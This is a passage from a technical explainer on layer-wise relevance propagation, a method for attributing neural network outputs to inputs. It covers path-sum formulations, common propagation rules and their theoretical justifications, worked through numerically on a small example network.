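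The first and third operations are matrix multiplications like those in a network's ordinary forward and backward passes, and the other two take little time. Samek and colleagues therefore estimate that an explanation takes about as much computation as one backward pass, and report that implementations on graphics processors can compute hundreds of explanations per second. Measuring the effect of removing each input separately takes one forward run per input, which is 50,176 runs for each 224 × 224 pixel image that VGG-16 classifies if each run removes one pixel.

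A single backward pass explains only one output. Explaining all 1,000 of VGG-16's class scores separately would take 1,000 passes, although they could all use the same stored activations. Each pass also computes a relevance score for every hidden neuron on its way to the inputs, so comparing hidden neurons requires no extra passes.

To divide relevance among the parts of a sum, LRP also needs the value of each part, which training software may discard. PyTorch, a widely used library, does not store these values for its gradient calculation because the derivative of a sum with respect to each of its parts is always 1. Lee and Millan Arias's program postpones the division at such points, continues down the network until it can reconstruct the missing values, and then completes the postponed steps. They report that computing time still grows no faster than for standard backpropagation, and that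 the program is practical for models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

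## Why relevance is a sum of products over paths

In Montavon's four-step version of the backward pass, the inputs x1 and x2 of the example network have propagation coefficients of 4 and −1. The last step multiplies these by the input values to give relevances of 8 and −1. A neuron's propagation coefficient is its relevance divided by its activation, so it measures the neuron's influence on the output per unit of activation. LRP can be written in terms of these coefficients as a sum of path products.

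### From relevance to propagation coefficients

Let cᵢ be the coefficient of neuron i, so that Rᵢ = aᵢcᵢ, and let zⱼ be the weighted sum at neuron j, including any bias. The basic rule is then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Replacing Rⱼ with aⱼcⱼ and dividing both sides by aᵢ gives

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · cⱼ

The activation of neuron i no longer appears, so the neuron's coefficient depends only on its outgoing weights and on what happens in later layers. The recursion starts with a coefficient of 1 at the explained output and 0 at every other output.

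In the example network, y has a coefficient of 1, so h1, h2 and h3 have coefficients of 3, 1 and 5. The recursion gives h3 a coefficient even though h3 is inactive and dividing its relevance by its activation would give 0/0. The ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 for h1 and h2 and 0 for h3. The coefficient of x1 is therefore 1·1·3 + 1·1·1 + (−1)·0·5 = 4, and that of x2 is (−1)·1·3 + 2·1·1 + 1·0·5 = −1.

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, use the same substitution to simplify the programming. The recursion looks like the chain rule of calculus with an extra ratio at each neuron. If the forward pass is rewritten so that the software treats this ratio as a constant, ordinary automatic differentiation returns the coefficients. (Some rules for transformers also hold parts of the forward pass constant.)

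### The sum over paths

Each cⱼ in the recursion is itself a sum over the neurons in the next layer up. Substituting again and again until the output is reached gives

cᵢ = Σₚ ( Π w · Π a/z )

where p runs over all the paths from neuron i to the output. The first product multiplies the weights along the path, and the second multiplies the ratios of all the neurons on the path after i.

Ancona and colleagues prove this by induction. In the layer just below the output, each path is a single edge, so the formula is the same as the recursion. Suppose the formula holds for every neuron j in some layer. Any path from a neuron i one layer down starts with an edge to some j and then follows a path from j to the output. Multiplying j's sum by wᵢⱼ and aⱼ/zⱼ extends each of j's paths back to i, and summing over j includes every path from i.

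The relevance of an input is its value times its coefficient, so each path from an input contributes the input value times the path product times the ratios. For the example network:

| Path | Input value | Path product | Ratio at the hidden neuron | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → y | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| x2 → h1 → y | 1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| x1 → h2 → y | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x2 → h2 → y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
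| x1 → h3 → y | 2 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 → h3 → y | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The path contributions add up to the output of 7. Their sums are 8 and −1 when grouped by input, and 3, 4 and 0 when grouped by hidden neuron. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the contributions from all paths that run through it.

The scores computed from weights alone fit the same formula. Setting every ratio to 1 gives the connection weights score, and also replacing each weight with its absolute value gives the aggregated weight of Tsang and colleagues.

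### When the coefficient is the gradient

The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron is also a sum over paths, as in the proof for the aggregated weight. It differs from LRP's propagation coefficient only in using the slope f′(z) of each activation function instead of the ratio f(z)/z. For a ReLU, both equal 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, so in a ReLU network the propagation coefficient equals the gradient. The basic rule therefore gives the same scores as gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it.

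Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, reached this result by following the fractions through two layers. On the path from x1 through h1, the basic rule multiplies the output by two fractions:

7 · (1·3 / 7) · (2·1 / 1) = 6

The 7 cancels because the output's relevance equals its own value. The activation of h1, which is 1, also cancels because it appears in the numerator of the first fraction and the denominator of the second, leaving the product of the input value and the two weights. The same cancellation happens at every active neuron in a deeper network if each denominator includes the bias.

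This helps in practice because gradient times input has no fractions, so it avoids the problem of small denominators. In the earlier case of x1 = 1.01 and x2 = 1, it gives h1's messages directly as 1.01 · 3 = 3.03 and 1 · (−3) = −3. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends the gradient form for this reason. An explicit version of LRP needs a small stabilising number in the denominator, which distorts the scores most where the denominator is smallest.

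The equality also means that the basic rule has the gradient's weaknesses. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a small network whose output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when both inputs change from 0 to −1, because a hidden ReLU switches off. The gradient is zero at the new input, so gradient times input assigns zero to both inputs, although together they caused the fall. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each activation with its value on a reference input and assigns about −0.13 and −0.27 to the two inputs. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT's main rule has the same path form, with (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) as the factor at each neuron, where z̄ is the weighted sum on the reference input.

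In deep networks, gradients also become noisy and less reliable, a problem Schnake and colleagues call shattering. The basic rule has exactly the same noise, so any advantage LRP has over gradient times input in a ReLU network must come from its other rules.

### Where the equality fails

With other activation functions, the ratio and the slope can differ greatly. For a tanh neuron with a weighted sum of 2, the activation is 0.96, so the ratio is 0.48, but the slope is only 0.07. Ancona and colleagues interpret the ratio as the average slope between 0 and z, which is a reasonable summary of how the neuron reached its present value. This interpretation requires f(0) = 0, so it fails for the sigmoid and for softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that outputs about 0.69 when its input is zero.

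The equality still holds with biases if the denominators include them, but the paths from the inputs then no longer add up to the whole output. In the earlier example with a bias of 1 at h1, the relevance of 3 that stayed with the bias belongs to a path that starts at the bias and runs through h1. Leaving the bias out of the denominator raises the ratio at h1 from 1 to 2. This doubles the product for every path through h1, which is what inflated the scores earlier.

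The terms in the products also depend on the propagation rule. If the rule adds a small positive number ε to each positive denominator, an active ReLU neuron with weighted sum z contributes z/(z + ε) instead of 1. With ε = 0.1, this factor is about 0.99 when z = 10, but 0.5 when z = 0.1. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls this factor an attenuated step, in contrast to the ReLU gradient's plain step from 0 to 1. Other rules increase the positive weights before multiplying.

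The path form holds under all these changes. Binder and colleagues write an LRP attribution as a product of matrices, one for each layer, just as the gradient is a product of matrices of derivatives. Multiplying the matrices out always gives a sum over paths. The rule determines the number attached to each edge, and the total is a gradient only for particular choices of rule.

### Adding up paths without listing them

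A network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons has a million paths from each input to an output, but those paths share only 20,200 connections. A fourth hidden layer of 100 neurons would raise the number of paths to 100 million and the number of connections to 30,200. The backward pass handles each connection once, so the computation it requires grows with the number of connections.

The backward pass saves multiplications by using the distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c). All the paths that enter a neuron by the same edge share that edge's weight. The backward pass adds up the products of the weights along the parts of the paths above the neuron, stores the total as the neuron's coefficient, and multiplies it by the shared weight once rather than once per path.

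Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, compare the relevance of a path to the probability of a trajectory in a Markov chain. In this chain, a particle starts at the output and jumps down one layer at a time, with probabilities that depend only on its current position. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its jumps. The relevance of a path is likewise a product of fractions, except that the fractions can be negative. Sum-product message passing, which adds up the probabilities of many trajectories, therefore works for relevance too.

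The layer-by-layer calculation can also add up only some of the paths. At each layer, it keeps the relevance of the neurons of interest and sets the relevance of the others to zero before continuing. In the example network, keeping only h1 gives 6 for x1 and −3 for x2, which is the part of each input's relevance that passes through h1.

### Walks through a graph

Individual paths matter most for understanding how parts of an input work together. Schnake and colleagues developed their method, GNN-LRP, for graph neural networks, which take a graph such as a molecule as input. In each layer, every node (here, an atom) collects information from its neighbours. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one per layer, along which information can travel. Each node holds many neurons, so the relevance of a walk is a sum over many paths between neurons.

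Walks can show that a group of atoms matters as a group. In a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, Xiong and colleagues found that a nitrogen dioxide group together with the neighbouring carbon ring was a strong indicator, which agrees with laboratory studies. Scoring atoms individually would mean rating each one as harmful or harmless by itself.

GNN-LRP needs one backward pass for each walk. At every layer, a mask blocks all the nodes except the one on the walk, and removing the mask from a layer sums the relevance of the walks through all its nodes. To score a group of nodes, GNN-LRP adds up the relevance of every walk that stays within the group, and the number of such walks grows exponentially with depth. The 2022 paper replaces the separate passes with a single pass that keeps all the group's nodes at every layer, so the computation grows only linearly with depth.

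To test whether the extra detail is useful, Schnake and colleagues started with an empty graph and added nodes in the order that, according to each method, would raise the output fastest. The table gives the average output during this process for four of the networks, so higher is better. They treated VGG-16 as a graph whose nodes are positions in the image.

| Network | Node scores with LRP | Walk scores with gradient times input | Walk scores with LRP | Random order |
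|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, synthetic graphs | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.72 | 0.75 |
| GIN, synthetic graphs | 3.60 | 3.23 | 3.92 | 1.39 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 19.58 | 19.95 | 20.05 | 15.27 |
| VGG-16 | 13.18 | 12.03 | 14.04 | 7.90 |

Walk scores with LRP beat node scores with LRP on all four, which suggests that the joint effects are real. But on three of them, walk scores with gradient times input did worse than node scores with LRP. For these networks, a better propagation rule helped more than a finer breakdown. On the sentiment task, GNNExplainer, a competing method that searches for important edges, did slightly better still, at 20.23.

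### The sum and the single strongest path

A sum over paths does not show whether a few paths dominate it or thousands contribute a little each. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, recover some of this information by changing the operations used in backpropagation. It normally multiplies along paths and adds across them, but it works with any pair of operations that forms a semiring, meaning that they obey the distributive law and a few other conditions. Taking the larger value instead of adding gives the value of the strongest gradient path, in time still proportional to the number of connections. Another choice of operations measures how evenly the gradient is spread over the paths.

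Earlier work listed the paths one by one, which was feasible for the 40,000 paths of a two-layer recurrent network. For BERT, a much larger language model, researchers had to use an approximation that could miss the right paths. Du and colleagues applied their method to BERT on a task where the model must choose a verb that agrees with its subject. In the last attention layer, most of the gradient went through the keys of the subject's tokens, which help determine how much other positions attend to them.

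Negative numbers make it harder to find the path with the largest relevance, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of the products, so multiplication no longer distributes over taking the maximum. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Xiong, Schnake and colleagues therefore search for the LRP path with the largest absolute relevance. To find the second-ranked path, they group the remaining paths by the layer where each first departs from the top path, find the best in each group and take the best of those. They repeat this to build a ranked list, then keep the paths with positive relevance. With a rule that favours positive weights, more than half of the paths on the list usually had positive relevance.

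The strongest path may not pass through the most important neuron. In the example network, the strongest path is x1 → h1 → y, which contributes 6. But h2 contributes more to the output than h1 (4 against 3), because h2's two paths add 2 each, while the negative path through h1 cancels half of the positive one. Similarly, in graph networks, many weak paths between neurons may add up to a strong walk between nodes. This makes the strongest walk harder to find exactly, because the search must combine sums with maxima, and Xiong and colleagues use an approximation. In language model research, attribution graphs usually rank components by their influence summed over all paths rather than by their strongest path.

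### A ReLU network as a filter on paths

For a ReLU network the path form is an exact description of the network itself, as well as of its explanation. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, writes the output as

f(x) = Σₚ mₚ(x) · xₚ · ωₚ

where ωₚ is the path product, xₚ is the value of the input where the path starts, and mₚ(x) is a mask equal to 1 for active paths and 0 for the rest. Biases enter as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. All of the network's non-linearity is in the mask.

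The mask is also a likely source of noise. A neuron whose weighted sum is just above zero has a factor of 1, but a small change to the input can turn that factor to 0, and with it the product along every path through the neuron. Satkiewicz makes this change more gradual by using factors between 0 and 1 in the backward pass, with smaller factors for weakly active neurons. The forward pass is unchanged. On three standard image classifiers, including ResNet50, people can recognise features far more easily in the resulting gradients than in ordinary ones.

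When the factors are softened, the path contributions no longer add up to the output. If the factor at h1 were 0.7 and the one at h2 remained 1, the total in the example would be 0.7·3 + 4 = 6.1 instead of 7. LRP with a stabilised denominator has a similar effect, since z/(z + ε) is also a soft factor that is smallest for weakly active neurons.

Satkiewicz proposes that softened gradients might still be faithful because the pattern of active paths largely settles during training and the softened factors approximate it. He expects this hypothesis to hold only in part. The images offer some support, but gradients can resemble the objects in a photograph without being closer to what the network computes.

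### Relevance for sets of neurons

If each path has a relevance, so does any set of paths. In 2026, Xiong and colleagues proposed the normalized relevance measure, which builds on this idea with a set of definitions modelled on probability theory. The measure scales the relevances of all the paths so that they add up to 1. In the example network, dividing by 7 gives the four active paths relevances of 6/7, −3/7, 2/7 and 2/7.

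The *joint relevance* of several neurons in different layers is the total for the paths that pass through all of them. For x1 and h1 there is one such path, so their joint relevance is 6/7. The *marginal relevance* of a single neuron is the total for all the paths through it, which is ordinary LRP relevance apart from the scaling. It is 3/7 for h1 and 8/7 for x1. *Conditional relevance* is the joint relevance divided by the marginal:

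R(x1 | h1) = R(x1, h1) / R(h1) = (6/7) / (3/7) = 2

This is the fraction of h1's relevance that the basic rule passed to x1. The fraction for x2 is −1, so the two add up to 1 as conditional probabilities would, but neither can be a probability because both lie outside the range from 0 to 1.

The whole measure follows from these fractions. The relevance of a path n⁰, n¹, …, nᴸ from the input layer to the output is

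R(n⁰, …, nᴸ) = R(n⁰ | n¹) · R(n¹ | n²) · … · R(nᴸ⁻¹ | nᴸ) · R(nᴸ)

This is the Markov factorisation, in which the way a neuron divides its relevance depends only on that neuron, not on the route by which the relevance arrived. For the path x1 → h1 → y, it gives 2 · 3/7 · 1 = 6/7.

A theorem then shows how to compute the relevance of any chosen set of neurons in one backward pass. The pass starts with the output relevance and moves down layer by layer. In a layer with chosen neurons, it passes on only the relevance of those neurons, and in any other layer it passes on all of it. It can stop at the lowest layer with a chosen neuron, because the fractions below it add up to 1 and would not change the total. Conversely, any LRP method whose fractions and output relevance are normalised computes the relevance of some set of paths. Methods that researchers had defined only as procedures can therefore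 be described by their sets of paths, including subgraph scores and methods that trace the part of a prediction running through one hidden neuron.

The normalisation assigns no relevance to biases, so an active ReLU neuron can have a ratio other than 1, and even the basic rule may differ from gradient times input. The definitions also require the terms entering each neuron to have a positive sum. Every active neuron in a ReLU network without biases meets this condition, but a neuron with a large positive bias can be active even when these terms have a negative sum.

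One experiment shows why a constant total matters. Xiong and colleagues trained a recurrent network on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the label. Normalised relevance was highest at step 80, while unnormalised relevance grew enormously towards the start of the sequence. The unnormalised rule used fractions that add up to 1.5, so the total could grow by half with every step back. Most common LRP rules conserve relevance, so they would have this problem to a lesser degree or not at all.

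A drawback of joint relevance is that the scores of a network's parts do not add up to the output, because adding a neuron from another layer to a set restricts the paths that count. Xiong and colleagues describe an alternative that divides each path's relevance equally among its neurons. For x1 and h1 together, this gives (8/7 + 3/7) / 3 = 11/21. These scores do add up across the whole network, which might make them useful for studying circuits, but in a first comparison on VGG16 they changed little when the chosen set changed.

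### How well joint relevance predicts interventions

To test joint relevance, Xiong and colleagues compared it with the effect of removing neurons. For neurons A and B in different layers, they define the joint contribution as

C(A, B) = f − f₋A − f₋B + f₋AB

where f is the output and the subscripts show which neurons are missing. The formula isolates the part of the output that depends on both neurons together. For sets in three layers it has eight terms.

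Their first network classified handwritten MNIST digits with 97.7% accuracy. It had 784 inputs and hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons, and they applied the basic rule. Each pair consists of one neuron from each hidden layer, and each triple adds an input pixel. For VGG16, they used other rules and 100 random photographs. They scored pairs of channels (groups of neurons that detect the same feature at different positions) and pairs of clusters of image positions. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and the joint contributions.

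| Method | MNIST pairs | MNIST triples | VGG16 channels | VGG16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Sum of LRP relevances | 0.457 | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.332 |
| Removing the whole set | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.344 |
| Sum of activations | 0.151 | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.162 |

Scoring methods against the joint contribution favours joint relevance, because both cover the paths through A *and* B. The joint contribution uses removals to isolate these paths. Removing A and B together affects every path through A *or* B, and adding up their separate relevances also includes paths that touch only one of them. Removal's low score of 0.196 comes from this difference in paths and not from approximation error, since removal is a direct measurement.

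In the MNIST network, joint relevance and the summed LRP baseline come from the same computation. The two hidden layers are adjacent, so the joint relevance of a pair of neurons is the LRP message between them divided by the output. Standard LRP computes all these messages in its backward pass, but the baseline keeps only the total for each neuron.

The network's design also gave reason to expect a high correlation for pairs. Each class score is a weighted sum of the upper hidden layer's activations, so if removing a neuron means setting it to zero, a pair's joint contribution is the upper neuron's outgoing weight times the change in the upper neuron's activation when the lower neuron is removed. Unless the removal switches the upper neuron on or off, this equals the lower neuron's activation times the two weights along the path, which is what the basic rule gives when biases play no part.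 The example network shows both cases.

| Pair | Path contribution | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|
| x1, h1 | 6 | 3 |
| x2, h1 | −3 | −3 |
| x1, h2 | 2 | 2 |
| x2, h2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1, h3 | 0 | −5 |
| x2, h3 | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ only where removing x1 switches h1 off or h3 on. The three joint contributions that involve x1 add up to 0, which is the effect of removing x1 altogether, while its path contributions add up to 8. In the MNIST network, removing one neuron out of 256 probably seldom switches a neuron in the next layer on or off, and the correlation of 0.947 is good evidence of this.

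The harder tests show the method's limits. For triples, removals can switch neurons in two layers instead of one, and the effects are spread over more than 25 million combinations, most of them presumably tiny. The correlation of 0.447 is still far above the alternatives, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. On VGG16, the method's lead depends on the size of the groups. It is large for single channels but small for clusters, of which each layer has only eight. For clusters, the simple sum of LRP relevances reaches 0.332, against 0.399 for the method.

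## Propagation rules for deep networks

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, so the scores can jump whenever a neuron turns on or off. In the example network, this happens where x1 = x2. The table compares an input on each side of that line, both with x2 = 1.

| x1 | Output | Basic rule (x1, x2) | Positive-only rule (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 3.04 | 4.04, −1 | 1.04, 2 |
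| 0.99 | 3.04 | −3.96, 7 | 0.99, 2.05 |

The output is the same in both rows, but h1 has turned off and h3 has turned on, so the basic rule divides the output according to a different linear formula. Each formula is correct on its own side of the line. The results of the positive-only rule, defined below, hardly change with the switch.

A deep network has far more of these switches. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the number of linear regions, within which the gradient stays constant, can grow exponentially with depth, which leaves each region very small. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs and measured the effect on VGG-16. The class score barely changed, but 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs switched, and 2,785 max-pooling units, which pass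 on only their largest input, selected a different one. The basic rule's scores changed by 1.5%, and those of three other rules by 0.06% to 0.11%.

### Epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator of the basic rule, with the sign of the weighted sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Adding ε to the denominator keeps it away from zero and also weakens the messages of neurons whose positive and negative terms nearly cancel. At x1 = 1.01 and x2 = 1, an ε of 0.1 reduces h1's messages from 3.03 and −3 to about 0.27 and −0.26.

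The drawback of ε is that each active neuron retains a fraction ε/(z + ε) of the relevance it receives, and this loss builds up with depth. With the usual input of x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 and an exaggerated ε of 1, the output neuron retains an eighth of its relevance of 7, h1 retains half of what it receives, and h2 retains a fifth. x1 receives 4.03 and x2 receives 0.09, and the other 2.89 is lost. The relevance of x2 is slightly positive because its negative message comes through h1, which loses a larger fraction of its relevance than h2.

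The gamma rule favours positive weights instead. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) gives the terms, which lead to this formula:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here w⁺ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows, the negative terms have less influence. When the activations are non-negative and there are no biases, the extra positive terms also increase the denominator of an active neuron. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that larger values of γ, especially in the lower layers, make the scores more robust and closer to Shapley values.

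With γ = 1, the terms at h1 change from 2 and −1 to 4 and −1, so h1 divides its relevance of 3 into 4 for x1 and −1 for x2. Nothing changes at h2 or at the output, where all the contributing terms are positive. The final scores are 6 for x1 and 1 for x2. For any γ, the score of x2 in this example is 2 − 3/(1 + 2γ), which is negative below γ = 0.25 and positive above it. The total is 7 for every γ, so checking conservation would not reveal the change of sign.

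The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative terms separately. Let pᵢⱼ be the term aᵢwᵢⱼ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and let nᵢⱼ be the absolute value of the term if it is negative and zero otherwise. The rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · pᵢⱼ / Σₖ pₖⱼ − β · nᵢⱼ / Σₖ nₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Terms cannot cancel in either denominator, and β controls how much negative relevance appears. But α and β fix the balance between positive and negative relevance in advance. With α = 2 and β = 1, the total size of a neuron's negative messages equals that of its whole relevance, even if its negative terms are tiny.

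The formula also assumes that every neuron has both positive and negative terms, which Gibaru and Nyiri observe is left implicit in the literature. The example network's output neuron has no negative terms, so with α = 2 it passes down 14 instead of 7. h2 doubles its share again, and the inputs end up with 20 and 2. At neurons with only one kind of term, Gibaru and Nyiri's corrected version divides all the relevance among the terms present, which gives the inputs 8 and −1. These values match the basic rule's because the positive terms at h1 happen to add up to twice the weighted sum.

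Even the corrected version can inflate the scores, because each layer can multiply the total absolute relevance by up to α + β. Gibaru and Nyiri tested α = 2 and β = 1 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden values can be negative. They found that the absolute scores added up to a median of 21 times the output.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule, which researchers also call the z⁺-rule:

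Rᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ / Σₖ pₖⱼ · Rⱼ

Every fraction lies between 0 and 1, so a neuron that receives almost no relevance passes on almost none, which explains the smooth scores in the first table. In the path form, the rule drops every path with a negative term. For each neuron along a remaining path, it multiplies the path by the neuron's activation divided by the sum of its positive terms. This ratio is 1/2 at h1, because subtracting x2 leaves half of the positive input. The path from x1 through h1 therefore contributes 2 · 3 · 1/2 = 3, and the scores are 5 for x1 and 2 for x2.

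In exchange for this stability, the rule cannot show evidence against a positive output. It also needs at least one positive term at every neuron that has relevance to pass on. ConvNeXt-Tiny often violates this condition, and the rule lost a median of 45% of the output on that network.

### Rules for the input layer

All of these rules multiply by the value of the lower neuron, so a black pixel with a value of zero always scores zero, even if its darkness affects the output. Developers have therefore designed separate rules for the first layer.

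The squared-weight rule ignores the input value and divides relevance in proportion to wᵢⱼ². It suits inputs that can take any real value, but it gives the same pixel the same fraction of a neuron's relevance in every image. *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, a guide to the LRP software package Zennit, describes the flat rule as treating both inputs and weights as constant, so every input of a neuron gets an equal share of its relevance. The resulting map is coarse and shows only which part of the image the first hidden layer used.

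For inputs with known limits, such as pixels, the usual choice is the box rule, which Zennit calls ZBox. It replaces the term xᵢwᵢⱼ with

xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − uᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest values the input can take and w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. A positive weight counts in proportion to how far the pixel is above its minimum, and a negative weight in proportion to how far it is below its maximum. Both terms are non-negative. A dark pixel with a negative weight therefore gets positive relevance, because a bright pixel would have lowered the neuron's activation.

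The next table applies the rules to the example network. The squared-weight and box rules start from the basic rule's hidden relevances of 3 and 4. The box allows values from 0 to 2.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.03 | 0.09 | 4.11 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 (corrected) | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Positive-only | 5 | 2 | 7 |
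| Squared weights in the first layer | 2.3 | 4.7 | 7 |
| Box in the first layer | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The sign of x2's relevance depends on the rule. Removing x2 raises the output, which agrees with the negative relevance that the basic rule assigns but not with the sign that most of the other rules give. A network this small has few switches, so it shows the bias that the other rules introduce but little of the noise they suppress.

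### Different rules at different depths

The balance between bias and noise changes with depth, so practitioners usually combine rules into a "composite". The basic rule suits the top layers because few switches lie between them and the output, and because the signs of their weights distinguish one class from another. Messages to the lower layers have already passed through many switches, so more smoothing there is worth the bias it adds.

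Montavon, Binder and colleagues combine the basic, epsilon and gamma rules along these lines in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) use a more gradual version for VGG-16 in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They apply the box rule to the pixels, the gamma rule to the convolutional layers, with γ falling from 1.0 in the lowest to 0.01 in the highest, and the basic rule to the fully connected layers at the top. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from a small patch of the layer below, while each neuron in a fully connected layer takes input from all of it. Another recipe, LRP-Composite, uses the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the fully connected ones.

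Comparisons between networks support adapting the rules to the network. Montavon and colleagues report that the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. According to *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), composites of rules work well for image networks, but the epsilon rule with a small ε is enough for convolutional networks that classify text.

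Stronger evidence comes from tests that change the image. Binder and colleagues took the 30 regions that each method scored highest, replaced them one by one with blurred copies, and measured how fast the prediction fell. On three image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a reference input and the actual one. Modified rules can therefore find important regions better than plain gradients, but these tests do not establish which composite is best.

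Sixt and Landgraf object that the arguments for particular combinations of rules are vague. They quote LRP's developers, who advise asking the user what kind of explanation is most understandable. A reader may find a smooth map easier to understand, but that is not evidence that the network used the features the map highlights.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition derives propagation rules in a more principled way. It uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus its slopes times the distance from that point. An active ReLU neuron is linear, so the expansion is exact as long as the neuron stays active. If the reference is a root point x̃, where the neuron's weighted sum reaches zero, the neuron's activation equals the sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) over its inputs, and each term is one input's share of the activation.

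A neuron can have many possible root points. For h1, every point with x1 = x2 > 0 is a candidate, and so is the origin if we use the slope from the active side. Deep Taylor decomposition picks one by moving from the actual input along a direction v until the weighted sum is zero. Input i then receives a fraction wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ of the neuron's relevance, so different directions produce different rules.

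| Rule | Direction | Root point of h1 | Fraction to x1 | Fraction to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (4, 1) | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Positive-only | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Box, 0 to 2 | (2, −1) | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Squared weights | (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a single neuron, the rules give x2 different shares of the relevance because they compare the input with different points. The basic rule uses an all-zero input, where x2 is lower. The positive-only rule uses a point with the same x2, so x2 gets no share. The squared-weight rule uses the nearest root point, where x2 is higher.

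Extending the derivation to a deep network also requires assuming that the relevance of an upper neuron equals its activation times a positive constant, called its propagation coefficient. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the coefficient can stay constant only within one linear region, and that the method does not keep the root points in the same region as the input. They checked this on a small network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and 1,000 random inputs. The theory requires the root points to have the same gradient as the input, but only 38.7% did under the gamma rule with γ = 1. About 14% gave exactly the same network output as the input, so moving to these points could not account for any of the output.

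Their theoretical objection is that the method has a problem whether or not the root points move with the input. If the root points stay fixed for small changes in the input, the decomposition reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root point, which is close to the noisy method it was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, their derivatives enter the relevance of the layer below. Because the user can choose those derivatives freely, the theory can justify any explanation.

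In 2026, Xiong and colleagues still cited deep Taylor decomposition as LRP's mathematical justification. The decomposition explains what each rule compares a neuron with, but the objection shows that it cannot justify choosing one rule over another in a deep network.

### Conserving flows and optimal transport

Gibaru and Nyiri proposed a different foundation in November 2026. They treat relevance as a flow that enters at the output and runs down the active connections, with equal amounts entering and leaving each hidden neuron. Many flows meet this condition, so they choose the one closest to a reference computed from the forward pass. They measure closeness by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another. This is a form of entropic optimal transport, the problem of finding the best way to move a quantity between fixed end points while staying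 close to a reference.

The main theorem uses relative entropy to compare the fractions by which each neuron divides its relevance with those of a reference. For any valid reference, exactly one flow is best. It has zero relative entropy and divides every neuron's relevance in the reference proportions. If the reference consists of the signed terms aᵢwᵢⱼ, the result is the basic rule. Using only the positive terms gives the positive-only rule, and using a weighted mixture gives the alpha-beta rule.

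Relative entropy is normally defined for proportions that cannot be negative, but these fractions can be, as with 2 and −1 at h1. Gibaru and Nyiri therefore compare absolute values rescaled to sum to 1, here 2/3 and 1/3, and separately require the signs to match those of the reference.

A minimum of zero means that the best flow reproduces the reference fractions exactly, so the optimisation involves no trade-off between aims. The theorem puts the rules in a common form, in which choosing a rule means choosing a reference. Gibaru and Nyiri state that it does not determine which reference to use or guarantee a faithful result.

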